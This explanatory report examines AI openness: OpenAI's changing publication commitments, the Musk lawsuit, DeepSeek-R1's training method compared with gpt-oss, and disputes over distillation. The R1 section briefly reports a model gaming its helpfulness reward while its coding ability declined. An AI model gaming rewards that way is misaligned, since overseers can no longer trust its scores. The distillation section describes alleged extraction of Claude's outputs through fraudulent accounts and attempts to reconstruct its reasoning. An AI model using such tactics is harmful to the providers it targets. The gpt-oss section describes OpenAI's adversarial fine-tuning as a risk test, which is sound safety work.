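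OpenAI made a broader statement in its tax returns, where, like every American charity, it must describe its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It used nearly the same words in its California registration in August 2017, but dropped them from its tax return for 2018.

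The later changes concerned other matters. In the return for 2021, OpenAI changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. In the return for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. This removed the references to safety and to being free of any need for financial return. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it planned to achieve the reworded mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits.

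OpenAI published its Charter in the spring of 2018, and Jack Clark of OpenAI attached the text to his testimony to Congress on 18 April (Clark 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less. However, it wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society, and a defender of secrecy could argue that it would not stay there for long if it published its methods.

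OpenAI removed the open-source clause from its certificate in April 2020. The new version, which OpenAI (2025) quotes in a court filing, says that the corporation "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. A month later, OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It then offered the model only as a paid service, which is a way of distributing the model but not of open-sourcing it.

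### The emails of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk about interviews in which Musk and his colleagues had praised open-source AI. He wrote that openness would not magically solve the safety problem, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous. He linked to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Early copies of the email hid the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a version from the court case that names Hassabis.

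Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later, summarising the essay's argument and concluding that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

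OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk first sued, as evidence that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The main text of its post ends the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. That remark partly helps Musk, because it shows that Sutskever intended to share everything for some time, though it also shows that Sutskever valued openness as a way to hire people.

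### The fast-takeoff argument

In *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander (2015) thought OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI progresses gradually, in which case the main worry is who controls the many AIs that will exist. But he also described a "hard takeoff", in which an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

The argument against openness, which Sutskever summarised in his reply, runs roughly as follows:

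1. In a hard takeoff, the first AI to improve this quickly soon becomes too powerful for any other AI to keep in check, so it matters a great deal who builds it and how carefully.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, so a careful laboratory needs more time than a careless one with the same knowledge.
3. If the careful laboratory publishes everything, an unscrupulous group with an enormous amount of hardware can use its science and skip the safety work.
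4. The unscrupulous group may therefore finish first.

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin who was campaigning for open-source AI, disputed the premise of a fast takeoff in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing to the computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Brockman defended openness on related grounds in March 2016, in a draft answer to questions from a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that if many AIs had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

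OpenAI's models have become more capable over several years of releases, which looks more like gradual progress than a hard takeoff. A sudden jump could still come later, especially if AI takes over more of AI research. Even someone who accepts the whole argument has little reason to hide every fact about a model. The dangerous group in step 3 already has the hardware but lacks the science, so it would gain from learning about a new architecture or training method but hardly at all from a compute figure.

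The argument also applies mainly to the period shortly before someone builds very powerful AI. By Sutskever's own account, that period had not yet begun when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023.

Brockman's draft answer for *Wired* shows that OpenAI was willing to tell outsiders about these limits. The fact-checker had asked whether the company was giving away all its research. Brockman wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He added, however, that OpenAI would always give away all the benefits of its research. Musk approved the answer, writing "Sounds good".

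### The lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI, its executives and related companies. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of these early on, including a claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract. Musk dropped a claim about an implied contract in October 2025. A contract would have been the most direct way to show that OpenAI owed him openness.

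Musk's case now rested mainly on the law of charitable trusts. Such a trust exists when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping them.

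In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up".

OpenAI later asked the judge to decide the main claims without a trial. It argued that Musk had not given it any cash directly. He had paid a sponsoring organisation and two donor-advised funds, which passed the money on. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up legal control of the money and may only recommend where it should go.

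OpenAI also argued that a donor can enforce a gift to a charity as a trust only if the gift was for a specific purpose, and that its accounts showed no gifts with such restrictions. On this view, a donor who gave because OpenAI had promised openness could not enforce that promise as a trust unless he had made openness a condition of the gift.

The case went ahead, and at a hearing in January 2026 the judge said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). The jury's answer would not have settled whether OpenAI had a duty to publish, because the question was about its legal form, and both nonprofits and for-profit companies can publish their research or keep it secret.

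The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April and lasted three weeks. According to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk told the jury that the case was very simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman and OpenAI denied there was ever a promise to remain a nonprofit forever. They said Musk had sued because he could not control the company. OpenAI had earlier published messages from 2017 in which Musk agreed to consider a for-profit structure, and it says he demanded a majority of the shares.

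In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said OpenAI had abandoned its commitments to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk's money had come with no conditions. Musk wanted the court to order payments of up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and break up the for-profit business (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). None of these remedies would in itself have made OpenAI publish anything about its models.

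### The verdict and the planned appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted its finding the same day. She told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

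The jurors first had to decide whether each claim had been filed too late and, if it had, skip the remaining questions on the verdict form. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the case.

International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, after all three dates, so a complaint about what the report withheld might have been in time if a court had treated it as a separate breach. But Musk's case was mainly about the for-profit business, which OpenAI had created in 2019.

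Musk said he would appeal, but he could not normally do so until the judge had also resolved the other claims in the case, which were mostly about competition law. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's coverage, which runs into August 2026, she had not yet granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. xAI has an appeal under way in a separate case against OpenAI over trade secrets about data centres.

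Law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the verdict was about a time limit, so it did not settle whether the complaint was right. They think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. In the United States, that job belongs mainly to state attorneys general.

### What the 2025 restructuring requires

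OpenAI negotiated its restructuring for nearly a year with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for the state's decision not to object:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. Both have the same mission, and the nonprofit's directors owe their duties, under Delaware law, to that mission and to the public.
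- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must publish the Charter, and must report to the public at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

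None of the agreement's 28 paragraphs requires OpenAI to publish research or disclose a model's architecture, training data or compute. The closest requirement is the duty to publish the Charter, in which OpenAI predicted that it would publish less. OpenAI could report on its progress each year without describing how it made any model.

The agreement also requires the company's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it deals with safety and security. If OpenAI withholds a fact for safety reasons, its directors should therefore be able to justify the decision without reference to profit. They have more freedom if the reason is competition. OpenAI gave both reasons for its decision about GPT-4, and the agreement has no rule for classifying such a decision.

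The company must also give the nonprofit access to its advanced research when the nonprofit reasonably needs it, on terms that preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property. The state thus accepted that the nonprofit itself might have to keep some of OpenAI's research secret.

### Arguments for a duty to publish

One argument for such a duty is that people relied on what OpenAI told them. Musk wrote to Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was "to attract top talent", and some recruits gave up a lot of money to join. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. OpenAI had publicly said it would encourage its researchers to publish. The announcement did not mention that Sutskever expected this openness to end.

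People who joined or donated before the Charter appeared in 2018 therefore have the best complaint, since anyone who came later could read that OpenAI expected to publish less. Musk is in a weaker position than most of them because he had approved of the limits in writing. It is also unclear what OpenAI still owes these people. It published most of its research while it was recruiting them, and a 2016 promise to let a researcher publish does not obviously entitle anyone to the design of GPT-4.

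Another argument is based on OpenAI's charitable assets. Donors gave it about $133 million between 2016 and 2020, much of it presumably tax-deductible, and OpenAI had dedicated its property to purposes that included open-sourcing technology. The public could reasonably expect to see the research these donations funded. But the argument is strongest for OpenAI's early research, most of which it published. Microsoft invested about $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, nearly a hundred times what donors had given, and models such as GPT-4 required funding of that scale.

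Musk's lawyers countered that Altman and his colleagues had moved the charity's staff and intellectual property into the for-profit subsidiary and left the nonprofit as a "shell". If so, the later models were also developed from charitable assets. However, the usual remedy would be to compensate the charity, and the OpenAI Foundation now owns a large part of the company. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation that the Associated Press reports. This gives the Foundation a reason to oppose publication, because giving away valuable methods could reduce the value of its shares.

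The public mission provides a better argument. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interest and normally has to account for what they have done. While the restructuring was still a proposal, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* told both attorneys general that the public were the nonprofit's beneficiaries and urged them to demand answers from OpenAI on the public's behalf.

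People cannot judge whether OpenAI is serving them if they know too little about what it does. They have good reason to ask what kinds of personal data and copyrighted work went into a model, or whether a new design makes the model harder to supervise, but much less need to know how many layers it has. An attorney general can examine sensitive details in private. The mission therefore supports a duty to account for important decisions, publicly where that is safe, but not a duty to publish everything.

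### Arguments against a duty to publish

OpenAI's main defence is that its mission is to benefit humanity, and that publishing is only one way to do so. Sutskever and Brockman both drew this distinction in early 2016, so OpenAI did not invent it after Musk sued. The distinction is also sensible in principle, because a charity for the benefit of humanity should not publish something if doing so would do more harm than good.

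OpenAI's founding documents committed it to less than is sometimes claimed. Murray and Andhov, for example, write that OpenAI's charter committed it to open source, but the 2018 Charter contains no such commitment and the 2015 certificate contains only the conditional one. Still, OpenAI put open-sourcing in the same article of its certificate as its legal purpose, which suggests that it was more than a temporary tactic. OpenAI removed the clause in 2020, after it had received most of its early donations. The jury never reached the question of whether the older wording still governs those gifts.

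OpenAI can also point out that its promises were conditional. It would "seek" to open-source technology "when applicable", and it would "encourage" publication. But if these conditions let OpenAI withhold its work for any reason, the promises would mean nothing. The open-source clause most naturally means that OpenAI would open-source its technology when this served the public. On that reading, a real danger would be a good reason to withhold it, but a wish to earn more money would not.

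Competition is harder to classify as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI believes it must stay at the frontier to fulfil its mission, so it can claim that almost anything that helps it beat its rivals benefits the public. That claim could be true in a particular case, but OpenAI should have to show that it is. Otherwise its directors could use the mission to justify any amount of secrecy, including secrecy that only protects profits.

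None of these early statements mentions training data or compute. The one in the tax returns, about sharing "plans and capabilities", is the broadest, and OpenAI still does much of this by describing at length in its system cards what its models can do. An argument that OpenAI should disclose its data sources or compute has to rest on its public mission, because OpenAI never promised to disclose either.

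A further objection is that OpenAI's rivals disclose no more than it does. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission "in the face of intense competition" from companies focused on private gain. Musk's own company has gone to court to avoid disclosing its training data. If OpenAI alone published its methods, competitors could copy them and reveal nothing in return, and the field as a whole might become no more open.

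Other companies' silence is a reason for OpenAI to be careful about what it publishes, but it does not release OpenAI from its own commitments. This reason is stronger for a new architecture or training method than for a compute figure or the names of the main data sources, which OpenAI could publish with little harm to its competitive position.

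## DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss: releasing weights and methods while withholding data

Some of OpenAI's competitors publish their methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1, and published a paper explaining how to train R1. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss and described their design about as fully as it had described GPT-3's. Neither company released its training data.

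### What DeepSeek published

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek made it by further training V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times GPT-3's compute and a third of the EU's upper threshold. Anyone can download R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

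The training method was the most useful part of the paper for other laboratories. DeepSeek first made a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping the reasoning separate from the final result. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

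Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage", which determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), saves memory and computation by omitting the second network that an older method, PPO, uses to estimate how well an answer is going. That network is usually about as large as the model itself.

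During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The paper gives the learning rates, batch sizes and number of steps. It also describes a failure in which the model learned to earn ever higher helpfulness scores while its programming got worse.

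R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 for o1. The table comparing R1 with OpenAI and Anthropic models leaves the architecture and size rows blank for all of those companies' models, so readers can compare the scores but not the kind or size of model needed to reach them.

DeepSeek described its data but did not release it. It gave the number of reinforcement learning questions of each type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming, and named two contest websites, Codeforces and AtCoder, from which it collected programming problems. It said far less about the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3-Base, describing them only as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English.

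### What peer review added

In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the referees' comments led DeepSeek to add technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, and to describe the model in less human terms.

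The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, as $294,000. DeepSeek based this on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took the largest share, with 512 chips running for about 198 hours. The figure excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the training of V3-Base, the existing model to which DeepSeek added reasoning. V3-Base cost about $6 million, so the $294,000 is less than 5 percent of the combined cost of the two models.

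To limit contamination, DeepSeek said it removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. The company acknowledged that the filter cannot catch paraphrases, so R1's scores on older tests may be too high. R1's score of 78.8 percent on China's 2024 national mathematics olympiad is reassuring, because the olympiad took place after V3-Base's data ends in July 2024. Readers can make this check only because DeepSeek published this cutoff date. To look for paraphrases of older test questions, they would need the data itself.

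The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, as people at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by those models. It conceded in the paper that some web pages in V3-Base's data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as anything in a scientific publication could be. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that the method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

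In written testimony to a US House committee, however, Mahmood (2026) called R1 the product of the first highly publicised "distillation attack". Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's outputs, but DeepSeek may still have used them, and only inspecting the data could settle whether it did.

Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, says in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a website run by *Nature*'s publisher, raises data contamination and limited safety tests as problems with the paper, and recommends mandatory, structured documentation of training data.

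### How others used the method

Other researchers took up the method within months. By September 2025, Sun thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Tunstall said researchers were applying the method to existing models and extending it beyond mathematics and programming. The recipe is now standard. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes it stage by stage.

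These researchers did not need DeepSeek's data because they could apply GRPO to any open-weight model, using their own questions and a program to check the answers. A good description of the training method was enough for research on it to proceed.

The missing data matters more for explaining why the method works. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning written out step by step, and that this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero may have learned to reason during reinforcement learning, or it may mostly have learned to use abilities V3-Base already had. An outsider could test this by training base models with and without such text, but would first have to know what was in V3-Base's training data. Researchers can do this kind of work with fully open models such as OLMo.

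### gpt-oss and GPT-5

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, its new flagship model, two days later. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two open-weight models' design down to the number of attention heads in each layer. The system card for GPT-5 has no comparable description.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Private |
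| Parameters | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 116.8 billion, 5.1 billion active | Withheld |
| Design | Mixture of experts | Mixture of experts: 36 layers, width 2,880, 128 experts per layer | A router that sends each request to a faster or slower model; their designs withheld |
| Compute | 147,000 hours on H800 chips, after the base model | 2.1 million hours on H100 chips | Withheld |
| Amount of data | 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model | "Trillions of tokens" | Withheld |
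| Data sources | Web pages and e-books; two programming sites named | Subject areas only | Broad types only |
| Reinforcement learning | Method and settings | Said to resemble the method for o3, an earlier model | General description |

Releasing the weights of gpt-oss made its architecture very hard to hide, but OpenAI did not have to publish the training time, 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so that many hours at full speed would come to 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30 percent of that speed, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

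Readers still cannot work out from the figure how much text OpenAI used. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so with 5.1 billion active parameters, the model would have read about 74 trillion tokens if the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, but only 25 trillion if they ran at 10 percent. OpenAI did not publish the percentage, and mixtures of experts often run well below peak speed. A developer can therefore disclose roughly how much compute it used without revealing the size of its dataset.

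OpenAI's disclosures therefore undermine the claim that architecture and compute are always too sensitive to publish. In 2024, Meta had published the same kinds of facts about its open-weight model Llama 3.1, including its 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and that model was much closer to the frontier at its release than gpt-oss was.

OpenAI could answer that it gave away little with gpt-oss. The larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and the model card cites earlier publications for nearly every part of the design. GPT-5 may contain ideas that nobody else has. Rivals would also learn more from its compute, which would show how much OpenAI was spending at the frontier and what it got for the money. These commercial arguments are reasonable, but they are not about safety, and they are weak reasons to withhold a model's basic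 dimensions once the model is no longer new.

OpenAI's safety review before the release concerned the weights, which it could not take back if attackers retrained the model. To simulate such an attack, its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. They also found that existing open models nearly matched this altered version on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what an attacker could already download.

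OpenAI withheld the data and the details of its reinforcement learning for both gpt-oss and GPT-5, which are presumably what it values most. Withholding the method is understandable, since DeepSeek's paper had just shown how quickly competitors can use a published one. OpenAI did disclose one fact about the data that matters for safety. It reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous biological knowledge.

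### Bostrom's argument about the leader's margin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, because more people can use and improve a technology if its developer shares it.

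Bostrom worried about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. If the leading laboratory is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend six months on safety work and still finish first. If publishing its science shrinks that lead to three months, the same safety work would make it lose the race. Openness about science and source code could therefore make it more likely that a developer can win only by forgoing any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals was plausibly good on balance.

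The verdict also depends on whose interests count. People alive today have more to gain from faster progress, since some of them will die before the benefits arrive. If future generations count equally, a delay of a few years matters much less than avoiding a catastrophe.

R1 is a good example of the short-term benefits. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, and DeepSeek used it to train six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, some of which can run on an ordinary computer. The release probably also narrowed the leaders' advantage, because it gave every laboratory a working method for training a reasoning model. By the summer of 2026, Chinese start-ups had made significant progress in closing the gap with the American leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It is hard to say how much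 of that progress came from published methods and how much from talent, chips and the companies' own discoveries.

Bostrom's argument gives much less reason to worry about gpt-oss. OpenAI released a model that was weaker than its best and built largely from known parts, so it gave up little or none of its lead.

The same history can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that keeping the method secret gained OpenAI very little time. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model, and DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests about four months later. If rivals catch up anyway, withholding the method mostly harms scientists and the public.

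That reading is somewhat persuasive, but R1 does not prove that secrecy is useless. OpenAI's release of o1 showed everyone that training a model to reason at length works, and knowing that an approach works is a large part of any discovery. DeepSeek might have needed two months rather than four if OpenAI had published a full account of o1. A few months could matter a great deal near the end of the race Bostrom had in mind.

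DeepSeek was unusually well placed to catch up, because its researchers had already invented GRPO and published it in 2024. Bostrom writes that one reason companies do open research is to build what economists call "absorptive capacity", the skill a company needs to keep up with the state of the art. A laboratory with this skill can make a lot of progress from a hint, where a weaker one may need the full method. Withholding a technical report therefore does least to slow the closest competitors, who determine how far ahead the leader is.

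### Distillation: learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The classic version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces this quantity:

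−Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns how likely each alternative is, as well as the teacher's most likely token. A customer of a commercial chatbot usually sees only the text, not the probabilities, but can still collect many thousands of answers and train a student to write similar ones. The customer can also ask the chatbot to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards.

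Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times (2026), also reported that OpenAI had detected new methods designed to get around its defences. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported on the memo later that month.

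In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

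DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning, and MiniMax's alleged requests focused on programming and the use of software tools.

In June Anthropic wrote that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). At the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The US government sided with the companies. In an April memo, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies strip out safety protections and sell products that seem comparable on selected tests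 at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including those in the US (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

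Some of the sharpest replies came from the United States. Tory Green, co-founder of the computing company IO.Net, complained that Anthropic had trained on the open internet and then objected when others learned from its model. Financial Express reported in *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* that Musk wrote that Anthropic was itself guilty of stealing training data. According to Mahmood, Musk's own company, xAI, has also accused Chinese developers of distillation.

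The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the factual claim is true. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, in some cases to particular researchers. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, and even if they could, the records would show only who collected the answers, not how much the answers improved the new models. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it uses the episode to argue for the chip export restrictions it has long supported.

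DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so distillation from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter for a later model. But those exchanges could not replace the trillions of tokens or the skill needed to train a base model.

### What a technical report would add

Competitors can already study a model's answers, so the protection a developer gains by withholding a technical report depends on which facts the report would reveal.

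A new and efficient training method is the clearest case of something that secrecy protects, because other laboratories cannot learn it from a model's answers. A student model trained on Claude's answers learns to do roughly what Claude does, but not how Anthropic trained Claude to do it, so the student's developer has to wait for the next version of Claude and copy again. A laboratory that knows the method can apply it to a larger model and perhaps overtake the original developer. R1's paper gave other laboratories this kind of knowledge.

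A model's answers show what it has learned, and sometimes repeat passages it has memorised, but they reveal little about the exact data mix, which depends on how the developer filtered and weighted its sources. The names of the main sources are much less valuable to a company that already has its own copy of the web.

Customers can learn little from a model's answers about its number of layers or training compute, so a report would give them new information. That information is less useful to a competitor who can distil the model. Someone copying Claude's programming skills does not need to know Claude's size, because the student model can be any size. Limiting access to outputs protects against distillation better than withholding these details does. Anthropic lists measures such as detecting suspicious patterns of use, verifying accounts and sharing technical clues with other companies,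 none of which depends on hiding the architecture.

These defences have drawbacks for users and researchers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, noted that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. The same restrictions can hinder researchers, since sending a model thousands of similar questions to study its faults may look a lot like trying to copy it. Developers may also hide more of a model's chain of thought because it is such good training material, which would leave outside safety researchers with less to examine.

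### China's open-weight developers and the draft export controls

By late 2026 most of China's leading AI companies were publishing weights much as DeepSeek had with R1. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the companies gave up revenue in return for trust, users around the world and a recognised name. They generally keep their training data, data preparation tools and training code private, so scientists can study the architecture of many of the strongest open models but not the data used to train them.

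The Chinese government has now proposed limits. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export a covered model's weights, source code, architecture design or methods for more efficient training. A large model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
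- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October. The most compute used to train one was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. They passed only that one because Chinese developers are short of chips and rely on mixtures of experts. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, only 95 billion active ones. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold.

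The reasons for the draft resemble those OpenAI gave for its silence about GPT-4. ChinaTalk distinguishes controls that protect intellectual property from those that protect state security, and says the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The commerce ministry stressed security in public. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson warned that some of the technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and could threaten national security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired them.

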